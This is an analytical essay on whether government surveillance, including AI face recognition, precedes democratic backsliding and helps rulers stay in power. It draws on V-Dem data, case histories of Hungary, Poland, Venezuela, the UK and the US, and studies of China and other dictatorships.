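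Sato and colleagues kept this finding in their 2025 revision, where it is one of three main results. The revision covers 63 episodes up to 2022, instead of 69 up to 2021, and puts more emphasis on how similar the order is whether or not democracy survives. In the 2022 version, they had highlighted oversight of the executive, investigations by the legislature and the independence of the election authority as possible warning signs, because all three seemed to weaken earlier where democracy broke down. That comparison is fragile, because democracy survived in only 7 of the 69 episodes.

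The sample also mixes very different events, including the German invasions of Belgium in 1914 and Norway in 1940, which reveal nothing about how an elected leader dismantles democracy. Averages across groups of institutions also hide some important exceptions. CIMA, an American centre that studies independent media, also uses V-Dem data but describes attacks on the press as an early step by would-be autocrats. The scores in the table above partly support this view, since censorship and the harassment of journalists both score higher than the independence of the high court.

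Sato and colleagues left out internet censorship, for which V-Dem has no data before 2000, and the Digital Society Project's monitoring score also lacks data for those years. None of their 31 indicators measures surveillance, so their finding is compatible with monitoring that grows before, during or after the attack on the courts.

Adding a monitoring indicator to the same analysis would not resolve this. If experts thought governments monitored social media extensively throughout the period, the indicator would have a low average and appear to fall early, even if monitoring had never changed.

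### Testing the order directly

A better test would follow changes in the scores. Morrison, Lundstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Chains in episodes of democratization*, introduce a method that may help, called Analysis of Chains. It is designed to find long sequences of changes across many variables, including variables that change at the same time. They argue that earlier quantitative methods could not analyse such sequences. So far they have applied the method to autocracies that were becoming more democratic. A natural next step would be to apply it to declining democracies, with monitoring among the variables.

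Another option is generalized synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened in a country if some event had not taken place. It could be adapted to test whether monitoring rises before backsliding:

1. Use countries where democracy did not decline to estimate the trends in monitoring that countries share, such as those caused by the spread of social media.
2. Choose a cut-off two years before each decline began, and use the years before the cut-off to estimate how closely the declining country followed those trends.
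3. Predict the country's monitoring score for the two years after the cut-off, and compare the prediction with the actual score.

If governments monitored more than the model predicted in the two years before the decline, monitoring rose first. Researchers must fit the model only to earlier years. If they included those two years, the model would treat any early rise in monitoring as part of the normal trend and hide it.

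The main obstacle is a shortage of data. The monitoring score starts in 2000, and only 28 of the 69 declines in Sato and colleagues' 2022 list began after that year. Thirteen began in 2010 or later, late enough to have eight years of scores before the cut-off. Declines still under way when they compiled the list would add some cases. The hindsight problem in expert scores would also affect the test.

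*Digital Authoritarianism*, a study unrelated to Dragu and Lupu's article, uses yearly data from the Digital Society Project to compare types of government. It finds that democracies have greater capacity for digital repression than autocracies but generally hold back from using it. Democracies under illiberal leaders behave much more like autocracies. This suggests that the capacity often exists before an illiberal leader takes office, and that the leader changes how the state uses it. Because the study compares governments under different kinds of leader, it doesn't establish whether an illiberal leader expands monitoring before or after weakening the courts.

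### How far the evidence supports the five premises

The evidence partly supports the premise that outsiders can observe surveillance capacity in time. Beraja and colleagues drew heavily on company announcements, and companies publicise sales even to governments with poor reputations. For example, an American company announced a deal with Kuwait, and a Chinese company announced one with Saudi Arabia. Observers could therefore have known about many of these purchases around the time they happened, but they could not have learned about spyware or domestic systems in the same way.

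Evidence that surveillance capacity rises before backsliding is weak. Among autocracies and weak democracies, surveillance purchases during unrest are followed by somewhat worse elections, but the analysis cannot rule out that elections were already deteriorating. It also pools the two groups, so the pattern may reflect autocracies becoming harsher more than democracies beginning to decline. The results are more consistent with surveillance capacity rising during backsliding than before it.

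The trade data count against the premise that surveillance capacity rises less often where no backsliding follows, at least for purchases in general. Mature democracies made an average of 18.2 surveillance AI deals each, while autocracies and weak democracies made 8.5. For smart city deals, the averages were 14.7 and 6.4. Beraja and colleagues say that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, relative to their imports of other advanced technology and after allowing for national income. That comparison is reasonable for studying demand, but someone watching for warning signs sees the actual purchases, and most of those are in countries where democracy is fairly secure. Panao found a similar pattern in governments' requests for Facebook data.

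Purchases from China distinguish only slightly better between types of regime, with an average of 2.2 deals in autocracies and weak democracies and 1.6 in mature democracies. A more promising sign would be a new purchase during unusual unrest in a country whose institutions were already weak. Each condition would remove some false alarms, but requiring weak institutions would make the warning come too late for many countries and miss any established democracy that began to decline.

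The entrenchment comparison is too small to show that surveillance helps rulers stay in power. Stronger evidence has to come from other studies, such as the same researchers' work on policing and protest inside China, or *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020), which examines the survival of autocracies.

None of these studies tests whether AI changes the relationship between surveillance and political control. Nearly all of the trade data concern AI, so they cannot be compared with data from an earlier period of wiretaps and ordinary cameras. The closest comparison is with Chinese arms sales to autocracies and weak democracies, which also rise in years of unrest. Governments may be buying face recognition at much the same times as weapons, and for much the same reasons.

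## The order of events in five countries

Case histories can date individual laws and purchases more precisely than cross-national data, and the five here show three different sequences of surveillance growth and democratic decline. In the United States and the United Kingdom, monitoring grew decades before the current decline in V-Dem's data began. In Hungary and Poland, the main surveillance laws came about a year after the decline started. Venezuela's government launched its best-known monitoring system after 17 years of decline. Five hand-picked countries cannot show how often surveillance growth comes first in democracies generally, but they show that the apparent order depends heavily on which event an observer counts.

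The table below counts a political use as confirmed if a court, an official body, a forensic laboratory or reporters with internal documents have established it. Political use means monitoring politicians, journalists, protesters or voters for political reasons. The start dates come from Nord and colleagues, who mostly list the last year before a decline, so their entry of 2009 for Hungary means the score first fell in 2010. Venezuela is no longer on their list because its score has settled at a very low level, so its date is a scholar's judgement, taken from Corrales (2024), *Venezuela's Autocratization, 1999–2021*.

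| Country | Main expansion of monitoring | First confirmed political use | First year of decline | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2011: a minister can approve secret surveillance by a police force | 2019: spyware on journalists' phones | 2010 | Voters removed the government in April 2026 |
| Poland | 2016: police get easier access to internet data | 2019: spyware on an opposition campaign manager's phone | 2015 | Voters removed the government in October 2023, and democracy has partly recovered |
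| Venezuela | 2016: the "fatherland card" | 2017: card booths beside polling stations | 1999 | American forces captured the president in January 2026, but his vice-president, from the same party, took over |
| United Kingdom | 2000: a law on interception and phone records | By 2012: police search phone records for journalists' sources | 2021 | Voters changed the government in 2024, but V-Dem still recorded a decline in 2025 |
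| United States | 2001: the Patriot Act | By 2005: a military database includes antiwar protests | 2024 | Steep decline in 2025, with elections largely unaffected up to then |

### Hungary

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in April 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution without other parties' votes. A new counter-terrorism police force, TEK, began work on 1 January 2011. According to Daily News Hungary's *Strasbourg turns down Hungary appeal in human rights case*, an amendment that year allowed the justice minister to authorize TEK to watch anyone secretly without a court's approval. The powers granted by the 2011 legislation included recording conversations, opening letters and parcels, and copying electronic messages, according to Privacy International's *Szabo v. Hungary (Hungary Mass Surveillance)*.

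Two employees of a watchdog group critical of the government challenged the law. Hungary's Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in 2013. By then, Fidesz had enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and changed the nomination rules in its favour. The two then took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016) that the law violated the right to private life because it lacked sufficient guarantees against abuse. Under the law, almost anyone in Hungary could become a target, and the executive could order surveillance with no independent check.

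The applicants did not have to prove that TEK had watched them, so the judgment confirms that the power was dangerous but not that it was used politically. The law was public from the start. It came a year too late to warn that the decline was beginning, though seven years before V-Dem reclassified Hungary as an electoral autocracy. But by 2011 the government's treatment of the constitution and the courts was already a clearer warning than the surveillance law.

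Ministerial approval also predates Orbán. A 1995 law let the justice minister authorise secret surveillance by the national security services, and the 2011 amendment extended this arrangement to a police force. If monitoring is dated from the 1995 law, it came 15 years before the decline, and governments of both left and right kept the law in place.

Hungary's use of Pegasus, the phone spyware made by NSO Group, shows how late secret purchases come to light. The interior ministry reportedly bought it in 2017. Amnesty International's forensic tests found traces of it on the phones of two investigative journalists hacked in 2019. The public learned of this in July 2021, and a senior Fidesz politician admitted the purchase that November. Outsiders had no proof until 11 years after the decline began.

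In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let the police ban assemblies that they judged to breach a "child protection" law, aiming at the annual Pride march. It also let them use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attendees faced fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). A 2015 law had already created the necessary register of faces, and the new rules mostly expanded what the police could do with equipment and records they already had. In June a record crowd joined the banned march in Budapest, and the police later said they would not fine the participants.

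Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party defeated Orbán in April 2026, has since accused the old government of much wider political surveillance. Enikos' *Ουγγαρία* (2026) gives his account of an internal review, which he presented on 4 December. Magyar said the main domestic intelligence agency had watched Tisza's politicians, his family and people who organised or signed up for the party's demonstrations. The review also covers attempts to break into the party's computer systems. ta3's *Magyar odkryl podozrenia zo zneužívania tajných služieb počas Orbána* (2026) reports that the review identified 40 cases that may have legal consequences, and that journalists may be among the people watched.

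Magyar is both an alleged victim and the political rival of the man he accuses, and parliament has yet to declassify the findings. B.T.'s *Magyar* (2026) reports that Magyar attributes them to an interim report the intelligence service sent to parliament. If his account is right, some of the most extensive political surveillance began only in 2024, about 14 years into the decline, after Tisza became a serious threat to Orbán, who still lost the election.

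The new government now controls the same services. Hüttl (2026), in *A jogállam egy Tisza-kormány alatt is ott kezdődik*, describes the lack of legal protection against political surveillance as a problem unresolved since Hungary's transition to democracy. The article treats the new government's promise of self-restraint as a rare chance to fix it. A government that does not plan to abuse its surveillance powers may therefore leave them in place, and its successor would then have them too.

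### Poland

Poland is the clearest case in which the government moved against the courts first. In October 2015, shortly before losing an election, the outgoing parliament chose five judges for the Constitutional Tribunal, two of them for seats that would not be vacant until the next parliament sat. The Law and Justice party, which won the election, used this overreach to justify a much larger one. President Andrzej Duda, its ally, refused to swear in any of the five, and on 2 December the new majority chose five judges of its own. The Tribunal ruled the next day that three of the original appointments were valid, but the government did not accept them. Nord and colleagues date Poland's decline from 2015.

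Poland's parliament passed the surveillance law on 15 January 2016, about six weeks after it chose the new judges. The law gave the police and other services easier access to data about people's internet use. Courts received summary reports every six months instead of approving requests beforehand. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland's surveillance rules violated the right to private life, as it had found for Hungary.

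The law was an ambiguous sign of the government's intentions. The Tribunal itself had ruled in 2014 that the older surveillance rules were partly unconstitutional and had given parliament 18 months to replace them, so any government would have had to pass a surveillance law by February 2016. The previous parliament had been working on one. The new law's existence was therefore weak evidence of the government's intentions, but the lack of judicial approval for surveillance was stronger evidence. Monitoring was also heavy before Law and Justice took office, when Polish agencies made well over a million requests a year for telephone data.

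Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau bought the Pegasus spyware in 2017 with 25 million zlotys from a fund meant largely for victims of crime. In 2018, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported technical traces of a Pegasus operator apparently working in Poland. The group later established that someone had hacked the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, an opposition senator, 33 times between April and October 2019. Brejza was running the main opposition group's parliamentary campaign for most of that period, and state television broadcast doctored versions of messages taken from his phone.

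After the change of government, the prosecutor general reported how many people the services had targeted with Pegasus each year:

| Year | People targeted |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 6 |
| 2018 | 100 |
| 2019 | 140 |
| 2020 | 161 |
| 2021 | 162 |
| 2022 | 9 |

The total of 578 includes ordinary criminal suspects, so it does not measure political surveillance. Still, use grew for years after the purchase and almost stopped once the Brejza case became public at the end of 2021. The 2018 traces came three years after the decline began but months before Brejza's phone was hacked. Someone who already distrusted the government could have used them to protect the opposition's campaign.

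Law and Justice built up monitoring after it had attacked the Tribunal, and used spyware against a rival, but the opposition still won the October 2023 election. Poland never became an autocracy under the party's rule. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index has risen by 0.228 since 2022, but remains below its 2015 level because parts of the party's legacy have proved hard to undo.

### Venezuela

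Corrales describes Venezuela as an unstable democracy in the 1990s, semi-authoritarian in the 2000s and fully authoritarian from 2015. President Nicolás Maduro introduced the fatherland card in December 2016, so by this account the card came after Venezuela had become fully authoritarian.

Taipei Times (2018) carried a Reuters investigation, based on confidential contracts and interviews with dozens of current and former employees, that traces Venezuela's interest in smart identity cards to 2008. In April of that year, President Hugo Chávez sent officials to Shenzhen to learn about China's identity cards, because millions of Venezuelans lacked the documents they needed to vote or open a bank account. At the headquarters of the telecommunications company ZTE, the officials saw that a smart card could also record finances, medical history and voting activity. One delegate, Anthony Daquin, said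 that officials were "looking to have citizen control". In June, Venezuela agreed to pay a Cuban state company $172 million for six million cards.

Daquin raised concerns about privacy and says that intelligence agents abducted and beat him in November 2009. He fled the country. The Cuban contract produced no results, so an observer who obtained it in 2008 and predicted mass monitoring would have been wrong for eight years.

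The government returned to the idea during the food shortages of 2016. It first hired a company in Mexico to build a platform for tracking parcels of subsidised food, and that platform became the start of the card's database. ZTE supplied the codes printed on the cards for less than $3 per account. Activists broke into the database in May 2017. Soon afterwards, Maduro signed a $70 million contract for "national security" projects that included a stronger, centralised version of the database. By 2018 as many as 18 million people, more than half the population, had cards.

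Employees' accounts and leaked screenshots show that the database could hold each person's income, property, medical history, state benefits, social media accounts and party membership, and whether they had voted. Venezuela had joined its records and could act on them by granting or withholding food, medicine and pensions. A 76-year-old man with diabetes told Reuters that a state doctor had refused him insulin because he had no card.

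Political use began soon after the launch. The Wilson Center's *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections* reports that people had to renew their cards at booths beside polling stations during the 2017 regional elections. At the May 2018 presidential election, voters could scan their cards at such booths to qualify for a prize, which they never received. State offices sent employee lists to the company that ran the database to find out which employees had voted.

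The database recorded whether people had voted but not for whom. On instructions from government managers, one organiser of food distribution nevertheless told recipients that officials would "find out if you voted for or against". The threat could work even if officials were unable to carry it out, as long as people believed it and depended on the food. A study by three Venezuelan universities found that nearly 90% of residents received the food parcels.

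Venezuela also had a cruder form of political monitoring long before the card. In 2004 a pro-government legislator, Luis Tascón, published the names of people who had signed a petition for a referendum on removing Chávez. Economists later matched such lists to household surveys and found that people identified as opponents lost about 5% of their earnings. If the list counts as the main expansion of monitoring, that expansion came 5 years after the decline began instead of 17, and 11 years before full authoritarianism.

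The timing suggests that the government sought monitoring because it feared losing elections. Chávez sent the officials to Shenzhen four months after losing a referendum on abolishing term limits, and Maduro launched the card a year after the opposition won a large majority in the National Assembly. But the government also had administrative reasons both times, first a lack of identity documents and then a shortage of food.

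The card gave no warning of the decline, but it appeared 17 months before the 2018 presidential election, which many foreign governments refused to recognise. Broad Horizon records that American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, after which his vice-president took over. His removal by a foreign army does not show whether Venezuelans could have voted him out.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom used to be the standard example of a heavily monitored but stable democracy, but on V-Dem's current coding it is no longer stable. Nord and colleagues added it to their list of declining countries in 2026 and date the first fall to 2021. They now class it as an electoral democracy, though it is close enough to the boundary that it might still be a liberal one. Most of the decline is in freedom of expression and the media. Scores for academic and cultural expression and for media self-censorship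 have worsened.

Central government paid for hundreds of street camera schemes in British towns during the 1990s. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set out rules for intercepting communications and obtaining phone records, and the intelligence agency GCHQ relied on it to intercept internet traffic in bulk. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, disclosed how much GCHQ was collecting. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 kept most of these bulk powers and set them out more clearly in law. It also introduced a "double lock", under which a judicial commissioner must approve a minister's warrant.

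This oversight sometimes failed. Official figures published in 2015 showed that, over three years, police forces had obtained phone records to investigate suspected links between 82 journalists and their sources. The government responded by requiring a judge's approval for such requests. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that bulk interception under the 2000 act had lacked adequate safeguards, including independent approval at the outset.

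The Court had therefore found similar defects in British and Hungarian law. An observer who used such judgments as a warning sign would have been equally alarmed about both countries, although Hungary's democracy was collapsing and Britain's had barely begun to weaken. The countries differed more clearly in who controlled parliament and the courts, and in what the government did after losing a case.

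Britain's recent decline began under a Conservative government, continued after voters elected a Labour one in 2024, and concerns speech more than elections. This differs from the usual pattern, in which one leader removes the checks on their own office. No good evidence links the decline to Britain's camera networks or interception powers. If the surveillance law of 2000 had been treated as a warning sign, it would have produced 20 years of false alarms before the score first fell. V-Dem's published list would still have supported calling the warning a false alarm in 2025.

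### The United States

Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and the president secretly authorised wiretapping without warrants the same month. In December 2005 the public learned of the wiretapping, and reporters disclosed that a military database meant for threats to bases contained reports on antiwar protests. The Defense Department closed the database in 2007, but Congress legalised a revised form of the wiretapping programme in 2008.

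Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The USA Freedom Act of 2015 ended that programme and left the records with the phone companies, where the agency needed a court order to search them. Congress kept the powers it had granted in 2008, which allow agencies to collect foreigners' messages and, along with them, many messages of Americans. In 2023 the government released a court opinion describing improper FBI searches of this material for 133 people arrested in connection with the 2020 protests and some 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

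V-Dem's score for the United States on the Liberal Democracy Index was 0.79 in 2023. It fell by 0.04 in 2024 and by a further 0.18 in 2025, the largest one-year fall in V-Dem's American data, which begin in 1789. In 2025 the score for legislative checks on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, and the score for judicial checks fell from 0.90 to 0.84. V-Dem rated elections as largely unaffected, but it reassesses them only in election years, so the 2025 rating is still based on the 2024 vote.

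The start date of the decline is debatable, because the same index also fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Donald Trump's first term and never fully recovered. The decline therefore began either about 23 or about 16 years after the Patriot Act.

Much of the new monitoring in 2025 came from linking records the government already held. An executive order of 20 March directed agencies to share unclassified data with one another and sought access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. In April the tax authority agreed to give the immigration service, ICE, the addresses of people it wanted to find. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received details on about 47,000 before a judge halted the sharing in November. The homeland security department also expanded a system for checking immigration status so that states could use it to check tens of millions of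 registered voters.

Some tools had come from the previous administration. ICE signed a $2 million contract with the spyware company Paragon in September 2024, under President Joe Biden. Officials suspended the contract within weeks to check whether it complied with Biden's limits on commercial spyware, and the Trump administration lifted the suspension in August 2025. The new administration also ordered a $30 million platform from the data company Palantir to help ICE choose and track people for deportation. In July 2025, Congress gave ICE about $75 billion in extra funding.

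Political use followed quickly. In March 2025 agents began arresting foreign students and academics who had spoken out for Palestinians. Officials later testified that an investigative unit had checked about 5,000 names, mostly from a private website that lists critics of Israel. A federal judge ruled in September that the policy violated freedom of speech. Early in 2026 the homeland security department sent technology companies subpoenas, which needed no judge's approval, to identify the people behind anonymous accounts that tracked or criticised immigration agents. It withdrew some of the subpoenas when the account holders went to court.

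In 2025, the attack on oversight came slightly before the order to join the records, a sequence that yearly data would not show. In January, Trump dismissed inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside the government, from at least 17 agencies. That month he also removed three members of the board that reviews how counter-terrorism programmes affect privacy, leaving too few members for it to act.

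### False alarm, early warning or inherited capacity

The American surveillance build-up after 2001 was a false alarm by the usual standards of forecasting. Someone who took the Patriot Act as a sign that backsliding would begin within two years, and repeated that forecast every two years, would have been wrong seven times in a row if backsliding began with Trump's first term, or eleven times if it began in 2024, as V-Dem currently dates it.

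Calling the act a two-decade early warning would require evidence that it made the eventual decline more likely than in similar countries. Australia, Canada, France and Germany also widened their surveillance powers after 2001, and Nord and colleagues list none of the four as declining. A warning with no stated period also cannot be proved wrong, because any democracy that eventually declines will have passed some surveillance law beforehand.

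Agencies searched the data every day, mostly for the purposes Congress had approved but sometimes improperly. The government of 2025 inherited working equipment, trained staff and very large collections of records, along with rules that it could reinterpret or ignore.

Inherited capacity is surveillance capacity that earlier governments built. Of the three descriptions, it fits the American case best. It explains how the government could expand monitoring within weeks of taking office, since joining existing databases is much faster than collecting the data. It also explains why the reforms after 2013 offered limited protection. They restricted what intelligence agencies could collect, but the most important steps of 2025 used tax, benefit and immigration records that civilian agencies held for ordinary purposes.

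The five histories don't establish that inherited capacity caused any of the decline. Trump would probably have dismissed the inspectors general whatever databases existed. The histories include no two similar governments that inherited different amounts of capacity, so they cannot test whether it had an effect. Orbán inherited the 1995 law, and Law and Justice inherited easy access to phone data, but both still added new laws and bought spyware. This suggests that either their inherited capacity was insufficient or governments of this kind expand monitoring whatever they start with.

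If inherited surveillance capacity matters, it is more a vulnerability than a warning sign, and the speed of the American decline makes that vulnerability more serious. According to Nord and colleagues, a decline of that size took Orbán more than four years and Serbia's Aleksandar Vučić eight. When decline is this fast, most of the time available to limit surveillance powers comes before it starts.

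### How often monitoring came first

Monitoring came before the decline in two of the five countries if the main expansions in the first table count. Other choices, all of them defensible, give very different results:

| Country | An earlier step | Main expansion | A recent major step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 1995 security services law: 15 years before | 2011 law: 1 year after | 2025 face recognition rules: 15 years after |
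| Poland | 2009 rule that companies keep phone records: 6 years before | 2016 law: 1 year after | 2017 Pegasus purchase: 2 years after |
| Venezuela | 2004 list of petition signers: 5 years after | 2016 card: 17 years after | 2017 database contract: 18 years after |
| United Kingdom | 1990s street cameras: over 20 years before | 2000 law: 21 years before | 2020 live face recognition in London: 1 year before |
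| United States | 1994 law making phone networks easy to tap: 30 years before | 2001 law: 23 years before | 2025 joining of databases: 1 year after |

Monitoring comes first in four of the five countries in the left-hand column, two in the middle column and one in the right-hand column. A looser definition could raise the count to five, because Venezuela had a political police force before Chávez took office. Researchers who choose which event to count after they know when democracy declined can therefore get almost any result. A fair study would have to fix a rule first, such as counting every law that removes the need for a judge's approval, and apply it to stable countries as well.

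As with Turkey, the order of events depends on which outcome is used. Hungary's 2011 law came after the decline began but before the country became an electoral autocracy.

The first confirmed political use came eight years after the main expansion in Hungary, three years after it in Poland and about one year after it in Venezuela. The true gaps may be shorter, since spying usually happens well before anyone can prove it. In all three countries, political use also came after the government had gained control of institutions that might have stopped it. This fits the argument that leaders weaken the courts before they turn surveillance on their opponents.

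Britain and the United States had confirmed cases of surveillance abuse long before their current declines. Courts, reporters or official reviewers exposed the abuses, and the authorities sometimes closed the programme or tightened the rules. The early British and American cases differ from Hungary and Poland more clearly in whether such corrections followed than in whether abuse occurred. An observer could check for corrections within months of a scandal, without knowing when the government bought the equipment.

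## Whether surveillance keeps rulers in power

Surveillance could keep rulers in power by preventing protests, by helping them survive protests, or by helping them avoid defeat at elections. The evidence that it prevents some protests is fairly good, but the evidence that it helps governments survive protests is weak. Hardly any research has tested its effect on election results.

### Face recognition and local unrest in China

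The most careful study of prevention is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who later assembled the surveillance trade data. They compared Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from the GDELT news database. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and face-recognition companies.

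Police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were 0.20 standard deviations higher, or less than one extra contract for about 18 extra events. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, peaked in the quarter after it and then fell back. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Departments that had bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs, which suggests that the police were using the systems rather than buying them for show.

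It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Because police buy AI where they have had trouble, simply comparing prefectures with more and less AI could make it look useless or even harmful. The researchers therefore looked at how prefectures responded to something the police do not control, the weather:

1. They collected 18 daily weather measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and noted whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China on the same day.
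2. They used LASSO, a statistical method that discards weak predictors, to find the combinations that best predicted local unrest. One was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere.
3. They added up the predictions for each quarter to measure how favourable conditions were to unrest.
4. They tested whether favourable conditions produced less unrest where the police had already bought more AI.

With everything measured in standard deviations, the basic result was

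Unrest = 0.918 × conditions − 0.008 × AI − 0.227 × (conditions × AI) + other terms

In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, conditions one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised it by 0.918. With one standard deviation more AI, the same conditions raised unrest by 0.691 (0.918 − 0.227), about a quarter less. The true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half, and the estimate is not significant at the usual 5% level in two of the four versions of the model. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

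AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not clearly reduce the effect of weather on unrest. This counts against the idea that well-run or technologically advanced prefectures are just calmer, although the margins of error for the two kinds of AI overlap. A prefecture's past unrest did not change the effect of weather either. However, the main estimates do not allow richer and larger prefectures to respond differently to the same conditions, only to have more or less unrest in any quarter.

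The reduction of a quarter applies to how strongly unrest responds to favourable conditions, not to all unrest. Under average conditions, one standard deviation more AI is associated with only 0.008 less unrest, which is almost nothing. That figure may understate how much AI helps the police, since they buy most where they have had trouble. The study therefore shows that face recognition probably dampens surges of unrest, but not how much unrest it prevents overall. Beraja and colleagues do not credit China's stability mainly to AI.

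The purchases also helped the companies. Those that won a first police contract after unrest released about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. One government's efforts to control its population may therefore make the tools better and more available to others.

### More arrests, less welfare

Face recognition could deter people from protesting, or it could help the police arrest organisers beforehand. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) examines the second possibility. A dictator can prevent protest by arresting the people most likely to organise it, or by keeping everyone else content with welfare and public services. Arresting organisers is cheaper, but the government has to know who they are. Xu argues that digital surveillance provides this information, so governments that have it should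 arrest more people and spend less on welfare.

Xu tested this on about 2,860 Chinese counties using the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance programme. Its first phase built population databases, internet monitoring tools and identity checks at places such as hotels and stations. If someone on a watch list booked a train to Beijing to petition, the system alerted the local police, who could stop them. The second phase added street cameras. Some places completed each phase earlier than others, so Xu could compare how they changed.

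In counties that completed the first phase early, spending on police, prosecutors and courts grew by between 3.6% and 11.6% more than elsewhere, depending on the statistical method. In the 660 counties that piloted the cameras, political detentions rose by about 0.1 per county per year relative to the others. The average was 0.13, so detentions nearly doubled. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

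The evidence on welfare is more mixed. Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties that finished the first phase early. In the camera counties, hospital beds and farm output also grew more slowly, but the numbers of welfare centres and school pupils did not clearly change. Xu takes the farm results as a sign that local governments were cutting support for the countryside. The pilot counties could also have been urbanising faster, in which case farm output might have lagged even without cameras.

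Xu's study shows that surveillance changes what the police do, but arrests do not measure protest. Arrests could rise because the police are preventing more protests or because they have more opponents to arrest.

According to Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu later compared digital surveillance with surveillance by people, using experiments, a national survey and the aftermath of a deadly 2015 explosion in Tianjin. Both kinds deterred people from taking part in politics. Because digital surveillance is less intrusive, Xu expects that governments can expand it quickly without much resistance.

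Surveillance may deter people less over time. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules because they regulate their own behaviour and watch one another. They say the effect weakens as people get used to surveillance and reconsider the risk of disobeying. If political participation follows the same pattern, a study of a system's first few years will overstate how much it protects a government in the long run. Carrozza and colleagues add that heavy monitoring and censorship may gradually erode trust in the government, which could make protest more likely.

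### Protest, violence and survival across dictatorships

China is unusually wealthy and well organised for a dictatorship, so findings from there may not apply elsewhere. Frantz and colleagues studied dictatorships around the world from 2001 to 2017, combining six of the Digital Society Project's expert scores into an index of digital repression. Only one of these scores covers monitoring. The others cover censorship, shutdowns and state-controlled alternatives to social media.

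They found that a one-unit increase in the index, slightly more than one standard deviation, lowered the probability of any protest in the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points. This reduction is modest, since 58% of dictatorships had a protest in the average year. A separate measure that also reflected the number of protests fell by roughly 6 to 10%. These estimates compare each dictatorship with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries cannot explain them.

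Other changes within a country could still explain the study's result. In Cambodia, one of the study's examples, the government blocked Facebook in 2013, set up a team to monitor the internet in 2014, and gained new powers over telecommunications companies in 2015. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used force against protesters, and it is hard to know how much each tactic contributed.

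When governments increased digital repression, torture and political killings also increased, so digital repression did not replace violence. Past digital repression helped predict later violence, but not the other way round. Frantz and colleagues think this is because digital tools help governments find their targets. In Egypt, hackers working for the state broke into dissidents' phones, and police arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result.

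This fits poorly with Dragu and Lupu's argument that better prevention may make killings rarer. Both could be true in different countries, since a government too weak to prevent large protests may still use what it learns through surveillance to choose whom to torture. The index may also reflect a coming crackdown, since a government about to use force has reason to shut down the internet first.

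The results on survival are much weaker. Across dictatorships, one more unit of digital repression was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, compared with an average risk of 3.7%. That would be a large effect, but it was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. When each dictatorship was compared with itself over time, the effect of increased digital repression was close to zero and statistically insignificant.

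The study could not have detected a small benefit to rulers, so this doesn't show that digital repression fails to protect them. Only 41 regimes collapsed during the period, and protests brought down about 23% of those that fell. If digital repression made collapse through protest 9% less likely, in proportion to its effect on protest in general (about 5 points out of 58), the total risk of collapse would fall by about 2%, from 3.7% a year to a little over 3.6%. Detecting a change that small would take far more than 41 collapses.

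The calculation also shows why preventing ordinary protests may do little to keep rulers in power. Most protests never threaten a government. If surveillance stops small protests but not the rare mass uprising, there will be fewer protests, but rulers will be almost as vulnerable as before. Surveillance would protect rulers much more if it stopped small protests that would otherwise have grown into uprisings, but neither this study nor *AI-tocracy* can show how often that happens. There is also too little evidence to tell whether governments that import surveillance technology become entrenched.

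### Uprisings that surveillance did not stop

Mass protests still occur under repressive governments. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Global Protest Tracker* counted more than 107 significant anti-government protests in the year to September 2026, at least 17 of them in countries that are not free.

Protests brought down the government of Bangladesh in 2024, although its score for digital repression was among the 15 highest of the roughly 90 regimes that Frantz and colleagues rated. In July students began protesting against a quota that reserved government jobs for descendants of veterans of the independence war. The government shut down the internet and its forces killed hundreds of people, but the protests grew. On 5 August crowds marched on the capital, the army did not stop them, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India.

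Bangladesh's case resembles those of Tunisia and Sudan. Tunisia's government had the third-highest score on the same list, behind only North Korea and Turkmenistan, and fell to protests in 2011. Sudan's also scored higher than Bangladesh's, and the army removed its president in 2019 after months of demonstrations. High scores therefore do not guarantee survival, but they partly reflect censorship and shutdowns, so these cases reveal less about how well the three governments could identify and follow their opponents.

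China's government has stayed in power despite failing to prevent many protests. In November 2022 people in many cities demonstrated against its strict covid controls, some holding blank sheets of paper to avoid displaying banned words. On 7 December the government made a major concession by abandoning most of the controls, and police then detained some of the participants. Surveillance may have helped police find them, but it had not kept the crowds off the streets. *AI-tocracy* would predict only that unrest surges less where police have more AI, not that police AI stops every protest.

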